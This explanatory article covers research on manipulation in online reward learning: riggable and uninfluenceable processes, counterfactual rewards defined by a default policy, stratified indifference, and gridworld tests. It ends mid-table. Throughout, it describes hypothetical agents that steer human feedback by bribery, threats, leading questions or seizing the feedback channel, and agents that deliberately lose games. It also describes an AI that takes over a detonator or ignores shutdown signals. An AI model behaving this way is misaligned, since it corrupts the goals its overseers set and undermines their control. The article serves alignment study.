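# Defining an agent's reward by what a human would have chosen under a default policy

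## What goes wrong when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and is trained towards behaviour that earns a high numerical reward. A designer writes the rule that calculates the reward, but a good rule is hard to write. Designers usually start with a simple one, find that the agent scores high with some easy behaviour that isn't what they wanted, then patch the rule and try again. Many researchers therefore let the agent learn the rule from people, by watching what they do or asking them what they want.

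An agent normally learns its goal before pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do both at once, over one continuous run. The advantage is that people can correct the agent as it acts. But their feedback also determines its reward, and its behaviour affects the feedback they give. An agent that chooses actions for high reward therefore gains by eliciting the feedback that is easiest to satisfy.

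*Reward function learning: the value function*, an introduction to the problem, contrasts two instructions. One tells the agent to look up what is right on a read-only list. The other tells it to use a list that it can also write on, or to ask the programmer. The difference is easy to miss, and a read-only list may become writable as the agent grows more capable. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes some ordinary ways an agent could similarly influence the answers it gets from people. It could choose which people to ask which questions, ask when they are tired, or use leading questions and deliberately ambiguous words. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

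### The parts of the model

An agent runs for a fixed number of turns. On each turn it takes an action and then receives an observation. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a complete history covers the whole run. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment determines the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has a world model, which assigns a probability to each possible environment and is updated as observations arrive. Its initial world model is its prior.

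A reward function gives a number to each complete history, and there may be several candidates for the correct one. A reward-learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate, given a complete history. This definition is broad enough to include a rule that sets the agent's reward to whatever the agent writes on a piece of paper, though nobody would ordinarily call that learning.

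Armstrong and colleagues write $a$ for an action, $o$ for an observation and $h_m = a_1o_1 \dots a_mo_m$ for a history of $m$ turns. The run lasts $n$ turns, so $h_n$ is a complete history. A policy is $\pi$, an environment is $\mu$, and the prior over environments is $\xi$. A reward function is $R$, and the reward-learning process $\rho$ consists of the probabilities $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The value of a policy at the start of the run is then

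$$V(\rho,\pi,\xi)=\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi,\xi)\sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n).$$

To compute a policy's expected score, we consider every complete history that the policy might produce. We score each whole history with the reward function that the learning process would have reached by the end of it, multiply that score by the history's probability, and add up the results.

The function learnt on the last turn should score even what the agent did on the first, because the alternatives are worse. An agent that scores its future by its present opinion of what is right can choose not to find out which goal is correct, even when it doesn't know. Armstrong's 2015 paper shows this with a deliberately absurd example, "Cake or Death". An agent gives even odds to two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which goal is correct.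 By its present opinion, asking leads to either one cake (worth 0.5) or three deaths (worth 1.5), an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead scores each outcome by the goal it would have learnt by then, asking is worth half of 1 plus half of 3, which is 2, so it asks.

Another alternative is to score each moment by the reward function the agent believes is correct at that moment. *Reward function learning: the value function* describes a household robot with levers that set its reward to cooking or to washing. Under this scoring rule, the robot sets its reward to cooking, cooks, sets it to washing, washes, and collects reward for both. The formula above is therefore the reasonable one, but it makes the agent's score depend on which reward function the learning process ends with, which the agent can influence.

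### One child, two parents

Armstrong and colleagues use a small example throughout. A child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent which to pursue, and takes the answer as final. The example has one turn, with two possible actions, asking the mother ($M$) or asking the father ($F$), and two possible observations, "banker" ($B$) and "doctor" ($D$). The banker reward function $R_B$ is easier to satisfy, so it gives 10 on every history, while the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives 1. Under the learning process, which never changes, the answer fixes the reward function whichever parent the child asks. The child's world model does change, and the character of the process changes with it.

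Start with parents who always agree. The child gives probability one half to both saying "banker" and one half to both saying "doctor". Asking either parent then reveals something already true of the world, and the expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent the child picks. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable: its result depends only on facts about the environment that the agent does not control. Formally, there has to be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, with

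$$P(R \mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n,\xi)$$

for every complete history and every reward function. In other words, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Here $\eta$ is easy to state, since it picks $R_B$ where both parents say "banker" and $R_D$ where both say "doctor".

Now let the answers be independent, so that all four combinations have probability one quarter. The child still has even odds of hearing "banker" from either parent. To say exactly what has stayed the same, Armstrong and colleagues define the expected reward function,

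$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n,\rho)\,R,$$

which is a weighted mixture of the candidates. Asking the mother gives, on average, the mixture $\tfrac{1}{2}(R_B+R_D)$. Asking the father gives the same mixture, and so does tossing a coin to decide whom to ask. A process is unriggable when this holds in general: from any history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

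comes out the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent may change its mind about the correct reward function, perhaps drastically, but it cannot choose a policy that moves the average in a known direction. Mathematicians call a quantity of this kind a martingale, since its expected value after the next step always equals its value now. A fair gambler's winnings behave the same way, and so do the probabilities of anyone who updates by Bayes's rule, who cannot expect new evidence to push a belief one way rather than the other.

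Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reward function in such a process depends only on the environment, so its expected value depends only on how probable each environment is. The agent's policy affects what evidence it will see, but not the average of the beliefs that the evidence will produce, because that average equals the agent's current belief. The policy therefore cannot change the expected value of the reward function.

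The converse fails, because with independent parents the process is unriggable but influenceable. Suppose some rule $\eta$ did underlie the child's learning, and take the environment in which the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of $R_B$, but cannot tell this environment from the equally likely one where both parents say "banker". The child's probability for $R_B$ is therefore the average of the probabilities $\eta$ gives it in the two environments, and that average equals one only if both probabilities do. So $\eta$ must give $R_B$ probability one in the mixed environment. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", $\eta$ must give $R_D$ probability one in that environment, but it cannot give both rewards probability one.

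In the last version, the child knows in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother gives $R_B$ and a reward of 10, while asking the father gives $R_D$ and a reward of 1. The expected reward function now depends on the policy, so the process is riggable. The child learns nothing by asking, because choosing which parent to ask is already choosing a career.

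The last two versions differ only in what the child knows, which should worry a designer. If a child with independent parents learns beforehand that the two will give different answers, and which parent will give which, the process becomes riggable. *Reward function learning: the learning process* makes this point about a household robot and uses it to motivate the stronger property, because an agent that knows more about the people around it is better able to rig what it learns from them.

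Earlier posts on the subject use "biased" to mean riggable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a setting "reward uninfluenceable" if, under every policy, the reward evolves with the same probabilities as it would if the agent did nothing. That condition compares probabilities across policies, so it is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable than to what they call uninfluenceable.

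### Even odds are not enough

An unriggable process blocks the crudest manipulation, but Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show what it leaves open. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black, and its reward function gives 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can either do nothing or swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. After a swap, an agent playing white gets a reward of 1 only if white does not win.

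Each reward function has probability one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing a game on purpose is far easier than winning one, and so the user who wanted a chess player gets an agent that deliberately loses every game.

The definition allows this because it uses an average. The two reward functions always add up to 1, so their even mixture pays one half on every game, however it is played. But the agent's score comes from whichever reward function applies in each game, and the swap changes which function goes with which side. The swap also makes the process influenceable, because even in a fixed environment, such as one where the coin will land heads, the reward function still depends on what the agent did before the toss.

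Armstrong had described the same difficulty in 2015, in a version of Cake or Death. The agent again gives the two goals even odds. It can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which is easy before it acts. Without further information about the goal, it will make three of the easy thing, which is worth 1.5 in expectation. Suppose it foresees that a reliable source will tell it "the right goal is the hard one". It would then make one of the hard thing, worth only 1, so it avoids hearing the message. If the message were going to be "the right goal is the easy one", it would be eager to ask. In both cases the expected probability that cake is the right goal is one half, whether or not the agent hears the message. But the message changes the probability of cake given some other fact, such as which of the two is easy to make.

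Armstrong had proposed "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that an agent's actions leave the expected probability of every goal unchanged. The example led him to strengthen this requirement so that the probabilities must also stay unchanged conditional on any fact. He acknowledged that he did not know how to build such an agent and that the stronger requirement might be too strict to be useful.

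The loophole also rewards impatience in less artificial cases than chess and cake. In *Rigged reward learning*, a household robot expects its owner home in an hour. The owner will then set a switch to tidying or cooking, with equal probability. If the robot sets the switch itself, and always to cooking because that earns more reward, it rigs the process. If it instead sets the switch at random right away, the probabilities stay the same and it gains an hour of work at a known goal, without learning anything about what its owner wants.

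The incentive is visible in a graph of the best score the robot can expect without further information against the probability that cooking is the right task. The curve lies below the straight line joining its ends. That line shows the score the robot could expect if it learnt the answer immediately and without giving up any reward, so the gap between the line and the curve is the value of learning. A random switch has the same value because it also makes the robot certain, half the time one way and half the time the other. Asking the owner and tossing a coin are therefore equally good ways to become certain in terms of expected reward, though tossing a coin is quicker.

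*Reward function learning: the learning process* describes a similar case in which the robot can ask either an adult or an infant, and the infant answers at random. The process accepts whichever answer arrives first, and the infant is one square closer, so the robot's best policy is to ask the infant. I think this is an obvious failure, even though the average reward function never changes.

### Giving up reward for certain

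Riggable processes have another, stranger defect besides manipulation. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If we modify the example, asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever reward function turns out to be correct. The table shows the reward for each action under each reward function.

| Action | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Reward function the child ends with | Score that counts |
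|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother under both of the possible reward functions, banker and doctor. The child asks the mother anyway, because the choice of parent also determines which function applies, and asking the mother scores 9 under the function it leads to, while asking the father scores only 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy sacrifices reward to another when, under every reward function the process might reach, every complete history it could produce scores lower than every complete history the other could produce.

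The robot with the levers does the same thing over several turns. Two uncooked pizzas lie one square north of it. Cooking each one earns half a point under the cooking function, and every turn of activity subtracts 0.05 under either function. A lever two squares east sets the robot's reward to cooking, and until it touches a lever its reward is an even mixture of cooking and washing. It could cook both pizzas and stop, which scores 0.95 under the cooking function and −0.05 under the washing function. Its best policy is to cook them, walk to the lever, and then stop, which scores 0.8 and −0.2. The walk lowers the score under both functions, but it raises the robot's own reward from 0.45 to 0.8 because the lever makes the cooking count in full. Armstrong and colleagues found the same kind of waste in trained agents on a small grid version of the parent example.

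A reader's comment under *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more human example of this pattern. Suppose the designers make sure that asking permission always scores higher than acting without it, under any reward function the agent could learn. The agent is considering whether to give someone heroin. If it does so without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and come to believe that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will come to believe that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking scores higher under both reward functions, but the agent still gives the heroin without asking, because it expects to score 5 by doing so and only 1 by asking.

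Armstrong and colleagues prove two results about sacrifice. The first is that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows its best policy. If another policy were certain to beat the best one under every reward function, one could pick a threshold for each function that is below all the other policy's scores and above all the best policy's scores. Because the process is unriggable, both policies face the same expected reward function, so the thresholds average to the same number for both. The other policy's value would be above that number and the best policy's value below it, contradicting the assumption that the best policy has the highest value.

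The second result is a theorem that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, in a way that preserves weighted mixtures, and leaves the rest of the process alone. Riggability suffices because a riggable process has a history at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions. The functions can then be relabelled so that each pays exactly one point more after the second action than after the first, while the function expected from the first action pays 1 after that action and the function expected from the second pays 0 after the second. The agent takes the first action, to get 1 instead of 0, and gives up a point under every relabelled function.

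The theorem does not imply that every riggable process leads to sacrifice with its original rewards. In the original example, where there is no penalty for asking the mother, the child's process is riggable but the child sacrifices nothing, because each reward function gives the same reward whichever parent the child asks. Subtracting a penalty for asking the mother from both functions is a relabelling, and it is enough to produce sacrifice. A designer with a riggable process may therefore see no sacrifice until somebody changes the rewards. The theorem also gives no measure of how large the loss will be or how often it will occur, and it does not guarantee that unriggable processes are free of problems, as the chess player example shows.

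It also should not be read as covering average losses. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out that an agent can be right to choose a policy that is worse in expectation for every candidate reward function. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be correct, and doing nothing scores 0 under both. Finding out which is correct and pursuing it gains 1 under the correct function and loses 2 under the other. The expected score under each function is therefore −0.5, but the losses occur only when that function is not the correct one, so the agent always gains 1 under the correct function.

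Uninfluenceability would rule out both the inverted chess game and the certain loss. (A further theorem shows that any unriggable process can be turned into an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, though this changes the environments and reward functions behind it.) But uninfluenceability doesn't guarantee a good goal. A process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable. The rule "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is too, as is "ask the infant" if only the infant's answer counts.

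The harder problem is that people are the obvious source of a good goal, and almost any process that relies on their feedback is riggable, because what they say depends on what the agent has done. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable too. *Reward function learning: the learning process* suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits. A designer who won't accept any needs a reward that depends on what people want but that the agent can't change by influencing them.

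## How can a default policy fix the reward?

Armstrong and colleagues introduce their answer with three instructions about an envelope. The first is for a new agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. The agent could burn the envelope or slip in a forgery, but neither would change what the person wrote, so an agent that properly obeys this instruction has an uninfluenceable learning process. The second instruction is to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour. That process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself and choose a function that is easy to satisfy.

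Under the third instruction, the agent must maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. That depends on what the person with the pen would have written in the agent's absence, which the agent can investigate but can't now change. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

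The agent may not know what the writer would have written under the default policy, but the message in the real envelope can still be evidence of it. That evidence is good if the agent leaves the writer alone and poor if the agent bribes the writer, so a bribe brings the agent no closer to knowing what its reward is.

### Running the default in imagination

Staying switched off is one possible default policy, but the method works with any other, including a policy of only trying to learn what people want. The designer supplies a default policy $\pi_0$, a world model $\xi$ and a reward-learning process $\rho$, which may be as riggable as the child's was. The agent uses these to calculate the counterfactual reward, which is the reward function that $\rho$ would have produced if the agent had followed $\pi_0$.

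The calculation starts with a single environment $\mu$. An environment gives the probability of every observation after every action, so the agent can work out what would happen if it followed the default policy there, even if it is really doing something else. It considers each complete history that the default might produce and looks up the probabilities that $\rho$ would assign to the reward functions at the end of it. It then averages these, giving more weight to the likelier histories:

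$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0,\mu)\,P(R \mid h_n,\rho).$$

The result is a rule $\eta_{\pi_0}$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, which is exactly what an uninfluenceable process requires.

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it next weights the environments by how probable they are given what it has actually seen:

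$$P(R \mid h_n,\rho_{\pi_0})=\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0},\mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n,\xi).$$

Here $\rho_{\pi_0}$ is the new learning process that replaces $\rho$. The weights come from Bayes's rule. An environment gains probability if it made the observations likely, given the agent's actions. The actions are not evidence, so a child who decides to ask the father learns nothing about either parent's opinion until the father answers.

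Finally, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value, using the value formula from before with $\rho_{\pi_0}$ in place of $\rho$. The formula is easier to interpret if we sum over environments first:

$$V(\rho_{\pi_0},\pi,\xi)=\sum_{\mu}P(\mu\mid\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,R(h_n).$$

To score the agent's real policy, we take each environment, find the reward function that the default policy would have led to there, and apply it to the history that the real policy would produce. The real policy has no effect on which reward function is used, and the default policy affects the score only through that choice. An agent whose default is to stand still therefore gets no reward for standing still unless people would have chosen a reward function that rewards it.

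This procedure makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it doesn't otherwise improve the process. For example, one rule sets the reward to whatever the agent writes on a piece of paper. If the default policy writes "cooking", then the counterfactual reward is cooking in every environment. The agent can't rig this reward, but it doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

### Why no policy can shift the expected result

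Because the new process is uninfluenceable, it is also unriggable, and the algebra is short. Suppose the agent has seen a history $h_m$ and is considering some policy $\pi$ for the remaining turns. The probability that it should expect to assign to a reward function $R$ at the end is

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{h_n} P(R \mid h_n,\rho_{\pi_0})\,P(h_n \mid h_m,\pi,\xi)
&=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)\\
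&=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes the definition of $\rho_{\pi_0}$ and changes the order of the sums. The inner sum is then the average probability that the agent will later assign to the environment $\mu$. By Bayes's rule, each term in it equals $P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi)\,P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\mu)$. The second factor sums to one across all complete histories, which leaves the agent's current probability for $\mu$. The last line does not contain the policy $\pi$, so the result is the same for every policy.

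Armstrong and colleagues give this argument for uninfluenceable processes in general. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a two-line version for the same construction, which they call a policy counterfactual. They use a hidden starting state in place of the later paper's environment. The probability of each starting state depends on the history so far, and the result of following the default policy from that state depends on that policy. Neither depends on what the agent will do next.

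The proof uses the agent's own expectation. If the agent's world model is wrong, an outside observer might predict which way the agent's opinion will move under some policy. But the agent picks its policy by its own expectations, so those are what matter for its incentives. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that when the agent's estimate of the world differs from the truth, designers should use the agent's estimate to define the reward.

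### When the father's answer is only evidence

In the example of the child and the two parents, suppose the default policy is "ask the mother" and the parents usually agree, with the probabilities below.

| Mother would say | Father would say | Probability | Reward function under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 0.4 | $R_B$ |
| Doctor | Doctor | 0.4 | $R_D$ |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.1 | $R_B$ |
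| Doctor | Banker | 0.1 | $R_D$ |

The last column follows the mother's answer because she is the parent the child asks under the default. If the child instead asks the father and hears "banker", only the first and fourth rows remain possible. The first row was four times as probable as the fourth, so the child now gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the banker reward function has probability 0.8.

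Under the original process, the father's answer would have determined the reward, so $R_B$ would have had probability one if he said "banker". Now his answer is only evidence of what the mother would have said. The probability of $R_B$ is 0.8 if he says "banker" and 0.2 if he says "doctor". The child expects each answer half the time, so the average is still 0.5, the same as the probability that the mother says "banker".

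How much the child learns from asking the father depends on how strongly his answer correlates with the mother's in the world model. If the parents always agree, asking him is as good as asking her. If their answers are independent, the child learns nothing from his, and the probability stays at 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the robot that preferred asking an infant because the infant was one square closer than the adult. If the robot's default is to ask the adult and the infant answers at random, the infant's answer is no evidence of what the adult would say, so the robot has no reason to ask the infant.

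The certain loss disappears too. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker", and asking her loses the child a point, the correct reward function is now $R_B$ whichever parent the child asks. Asking the father scores 10 and asking the mother scores 9, so the child asks the father.

In the chess example, suppose the default policy is to leave the reward functions alone. If the coin lands heads, the default would have led to the function that rewards a win for white. That function remains the agent's reward even if the agent has made the swap, so the agent playing white still has to win.

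### A default that nobody would want the agent to follow

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to a robot at a concert where alcohol is on sale. Half the people arriving are old enough to drink, and judging by appearance is right two times out of three. At the door, the robot can give a person a wristband marked "18 and over", refuse one, or ask for identification. It loses a point for asking. There is a one per cent chance that a human will check the person afterwards, correct a wrong decision and deduct a point from the robot. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses a point for serving somebody without one.

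Each task works well separately. With only the door reward, the robot gives wristbands to the people who look old enough. With only the bar reward, it serves the people who have wristbands. But when it maximises the total, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. The wristbands were supposed to show whom to serve, but the robot controls who gets one. Giving one to everyone earns it 0.99 points per person on average, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance at the door.

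The bar reward can instead depend on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. Adults would have received one and minors would not, so the reward then depends on whether the person is an adult. Handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the reward, and Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot will give wristbands and drinks exactly to the people it believes are old enough.

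The default here is a bad policy. It bothers every guest with requests for identification, and because the second request just makes the robot serve or refuse a drink at random, it averages minus one point per person. But the robot never has to carry it out. Knowing a guest's age for certain would raise its expected bar reward by only about a third of a point, less than the one point it would lose by asking. The robot judges age by appearance instead, and uses the default only to define what it is trying to guess.

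The drawback of this approach is that the reward no longer depends on the actual wristband. If a venue manager wanted to control the robot by handing out wristbands personally, the robot would treat them only as evidence of age and could ignore them. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this drawback and consider the method unsuitable where people need the actual event to control the agent.

### The lottery that earlier schemes got wrong

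The idea grew out of attempts to stop an AI from interfering with a human decision by making it indifferent to the outcome. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator watching over an AI. An AI that would rather not be destroyed has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which an indifferent AI would lack. Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection also presents an "indifferent" agent as a way to avoid manipulation of the learning process.

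When people have yet to choose an agent's reward function, indifference means adjusting the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by influencing their choice. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, uses a lottery to show how such adjustments fail. People will choose between two reward functions, $u$ and $v$, with equal probability, but the agent can force either choice. It also has a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can spend the money, after people have chosen, to raise either $u$ or $v$ to 1. Otherwise $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.5.

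If the agent leaves people alone, it expects a reward of 0.1 when they choose $u$ and 0.55 when they choose $v$, an average of 0.325. Without an adjustment, it would force them to choose $v$, because that raises its expected reward to 0.55. One adjustment adds a compensating term to the reward whenever people choose $v$, so that the agent expects the same as when they choose $u$. A more symmetrical adjustment scores every action as if people were still equally likely to choose $u$ or $v$.

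The agent can defeat both adjustments by making people choose $u$ if the ticket wins and $v$ if it loses. Whenever they choose $u$, the ticket has won, so $u$ is worth 1. The first adjustment gives the agent the same amount when people choose $v$, so its expected score is 1. The second gives it half of 1 plus half of 0.5, which is 0.75. Either way, the agent acts as though it had greatly improved its chance of winning the lottery, although it has only changed what people choose after the draw. Armstrong's posts call this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

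The second adjustment keeps the probability of each choice fixed at one half, but it takes the value of $u$ from the cases where people actually choose $u$. The agent can control which cases those are. Once it has tied the choice to the ticket, people choose $u$ exactly when the agent wins.

Armstrong's repair, which he called stratified indifference, sorts the cases by what people would have chosen if the agent had taken a default action, written $\varnothing$. The value of an action $a$ is then

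$$E_s(a)=P(u\mid\varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,u}(u\mid a)+P(v\mid\varnothing)\,E_{\varnothing,v}(v\mid a).$$

In this formula, $P(u\mid\varnothing)$ is the probability that people would choose $u$ under the default, and $E_{\varnothing,u}(u\mid a)$ is the average score of $a$ under $u$ in the cases where they would have chosen $u$. The choice under the default doesn't depend on the lottery, so the ticket wins in a tenth of the cases in each group. The agent can't move a winning ticket from one group to the other.

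| Ticket | Choice under the default | Probability | Score if the agent does nothing | Score if it ties the choice to the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses | $u$ | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses | $v$ | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wins | $u$ | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Wins | $v$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.325 and the manipulation is worth 0.3. In the first row, the manipulation makes people choose $v$, but the agent gets no credit for this because they would have chosen $u$. In the last row, the manipulation does harm because people would have chosen $v$, but the agent has made them choose $u$ and will later spend its winnings on $u$ while $v$ stays at 0.5.

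That loss occurs because this early version of the agent switches to whichever function people actually choose. As Armstrong noted, the agent is not "reflectively stable", since its later self pursues something its earlier self didn't want. If it instead kept the function the default would have led to, as it does in the 2020 construction, it would spend the winnings on $v$. The last row would then contain 1 in both columns, and the manipulation would be worth 0.325, the same as doing nothing.

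The repair can still allow the situation that the manipulation produces if it comes about in another way. In that situation, people choose $u$ with probability 0.1, $u$ is worth 1 when chosen, and $v$ is worth 0.5 when chosen. Suppose an action instead made $u$ worth 1 and $v$ worth 0.5 with certainty, while a separate process lowered the probability of $u$ to 0.1. The stratified value of this action is 0.75, and the agent should take it. The figures are the same, but $u$ has now really improved in the cases where people would have chosen it.

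### From stratification to the counterfactual reward

A commenter under the post tested the idea on an AI with an off switch. Impatient people would switch off an AI that does nothing, while patient people never would. On the commenter's reading, the AI aims to find out which kind of people it is dealing with, and to shut down if they are impatient. It would consider their responses to its real actions only as evidence of how patient they are, so it would sometimes ignore the shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed and pointed to a clearer explanation he had written.

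*Simplified explanation of stratification* uses an example close to the envelope one. People have written the correct reward function on a piece of paper, and the AI will read it in an hour. An ordinary AI would overwrite the paper with an easier function, but a stratified AI has no reason to, because its reward depends on what the paper would have contained if the AI had done nothing.

If people change their minds during the hour, the change counts only if it would also have happened under the default policy. If they change their minds only because they see the AI behaving badly, the AI goes on pursuing their original choice. The post offers no solution to this problem. People can legitimately learn from what an AI does, but an AI can also manipulate them, and according to the post, a diagram of causes and effects is probably not enough to tell the two apart.

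*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* is now dated 23 May 2017, but a comment under it dates from 30 August 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) listed the simplified explanation as new in its newsletter of 3 September 2016, so stratification dates from the summer of 2016. By mid-September, *Stratified learning and action* had pointed out that the default could be an "obsessive learning policy" instead of inaction.

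Armstrong restated the idea in terms of reward-learning processes in June 2017. *The best value indifference method so far*, one of his posts from that month, describes problems he saw with the older schemes. The lottery defeats one of them. Another makes the agent care only about the rare cases in which a random physical event, rather than a human, presses or blocks a button. Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, had explored counterfactuals built on events that the AI can't manipulate, and a commenter had warned that reasoning from extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs. The 2017 post describes a practical version of this problem, in which the agent acts as if a human will never genuinely press the button, so it is unprepared for people who try to press it, find that it doesn't work and start to resist.

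Neither scheme let the agent learn usefully, because neither distinguished finding out what people intend from influencing it. The post's own remedy adjusts the agent's probabilities after each action to cancel any shift that the action was expected to cause. This makes the process unriggable, so the agent no longer gains from the lottery trick. But an unriggable process may still be influenceable, as the chess example shows. According to the post, extending the remedy to cover influence leads to the counterfactual approach, which Armstrong used to call "stratification" before he realised what it was.

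## What did agents with such a reward do in small test worlds?

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual reward by turning the example of the child and two parents into a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one step at a time. The board is four squares wide and three high.

| | Money | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Start | | Mother |
| | Stethoscope | | |

Under the banker reward function $R_B$, the agent gets 10 for reaching the money and nothing for reaching the stethoscope. Under the doctor reward function $R_D$, it gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope and nothing for reaching the money. Both functions subtract 0.1 for every move. A run ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves.

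The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and under the original learning process the first answer determines which reward function is correct. Unlike the child in the one-turn version, this agent can also go to the money or the stethoscope without asking anyone. If it does, the process gives each reward function a probability of one half, so the agent's score is the average of its scores under the two.

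The agents learnt to move by Q-learning, in which a program estimates the total reward that each action in each situation will lead to, and corrects the estimate after every move. Each situation, or belief state, combines the agent's square with its belief about the reward. There are twelve squares and three possible beliefs (certainly banker, certainly doctor, or even odds), so there are 36 belief states. The agents chose one move in ten at random, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

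The experiment compared two agents. The "standard" agent used the original learning process. The "counterfactual" agent used the reward function that this process would have produced if the agent had followed a default policy of moving east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall. The counterfactual agent's correct reward function is therefore whichever one the mother would name.

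An agent's nominal value is the score it expects according to its own learning process. Armstrong and colleagues use "true value" to mean the score that the same behaviour earns under the function the mother would name. The two values are always equal for the counterfactual agent.

| What the agent knows at the start | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, nominal | Standard agent, true |
|---|---|---|---|
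| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The parents agree, with even odds of either answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

### Asking when the answer is already known

In the first case, the counterfactual agent knows what the mother would say, so it steps north to the money and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9.

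The standard agent knows it too, but its learning process gives $R_B$ a probability of one only after the mother has answered. If it went straight to the money, half of its score would come from $R_D$, and it would get only 4.9. If it asked the father, he would say "doctor", and it could then get at most 0.7. So it walks two squares to the mother, walks back and takes the money, scoring 9.5 in five moves.

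The agent is certain to lose reward by taking this detour to hear something it already knows. Going straight to the money scores 9.9 under $R_B$ and −0.1 under $R_D$, while visiting the mother on the way scores 9.5 and −0.5, which is 0.4 less under both functions.

### Refusing to ask

When both parents will say "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes south to the stethoscope and scores 0.9. The standard agent expects a higher score if it never asks. Asking either parent would make $R_D$ certain, and after visiting the father it could score at most 0.7. If it avoids both parents, $R_B$ keeps a probability of one half, so the agent goes north to the money, expecting to score 4.9. But the mother would have said "doctor", so the money is worth nothing and the agent's true score is −0.1, the penalty for the move.

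The parents agree here, so the agent can't gain by choosing between them. The process is riggable because it assigns equal odds when the agent hasn't asked, even if the agent knows what the answer would be. The same rule does no harm in the last row of the table, where the agent doesn't know whether the parents favour banking or medicine. Bayes's rule would also give equal odds there, so the process is uninfluenceable.

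### Asking the nearer parent

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Fetching either object after visiting him takes three moves. The agent expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. Its true score depends on whether the mother would have agreed with him.

| Mother would say | Father says | Standard agent takes | True score |
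|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | Money | 9.7 |
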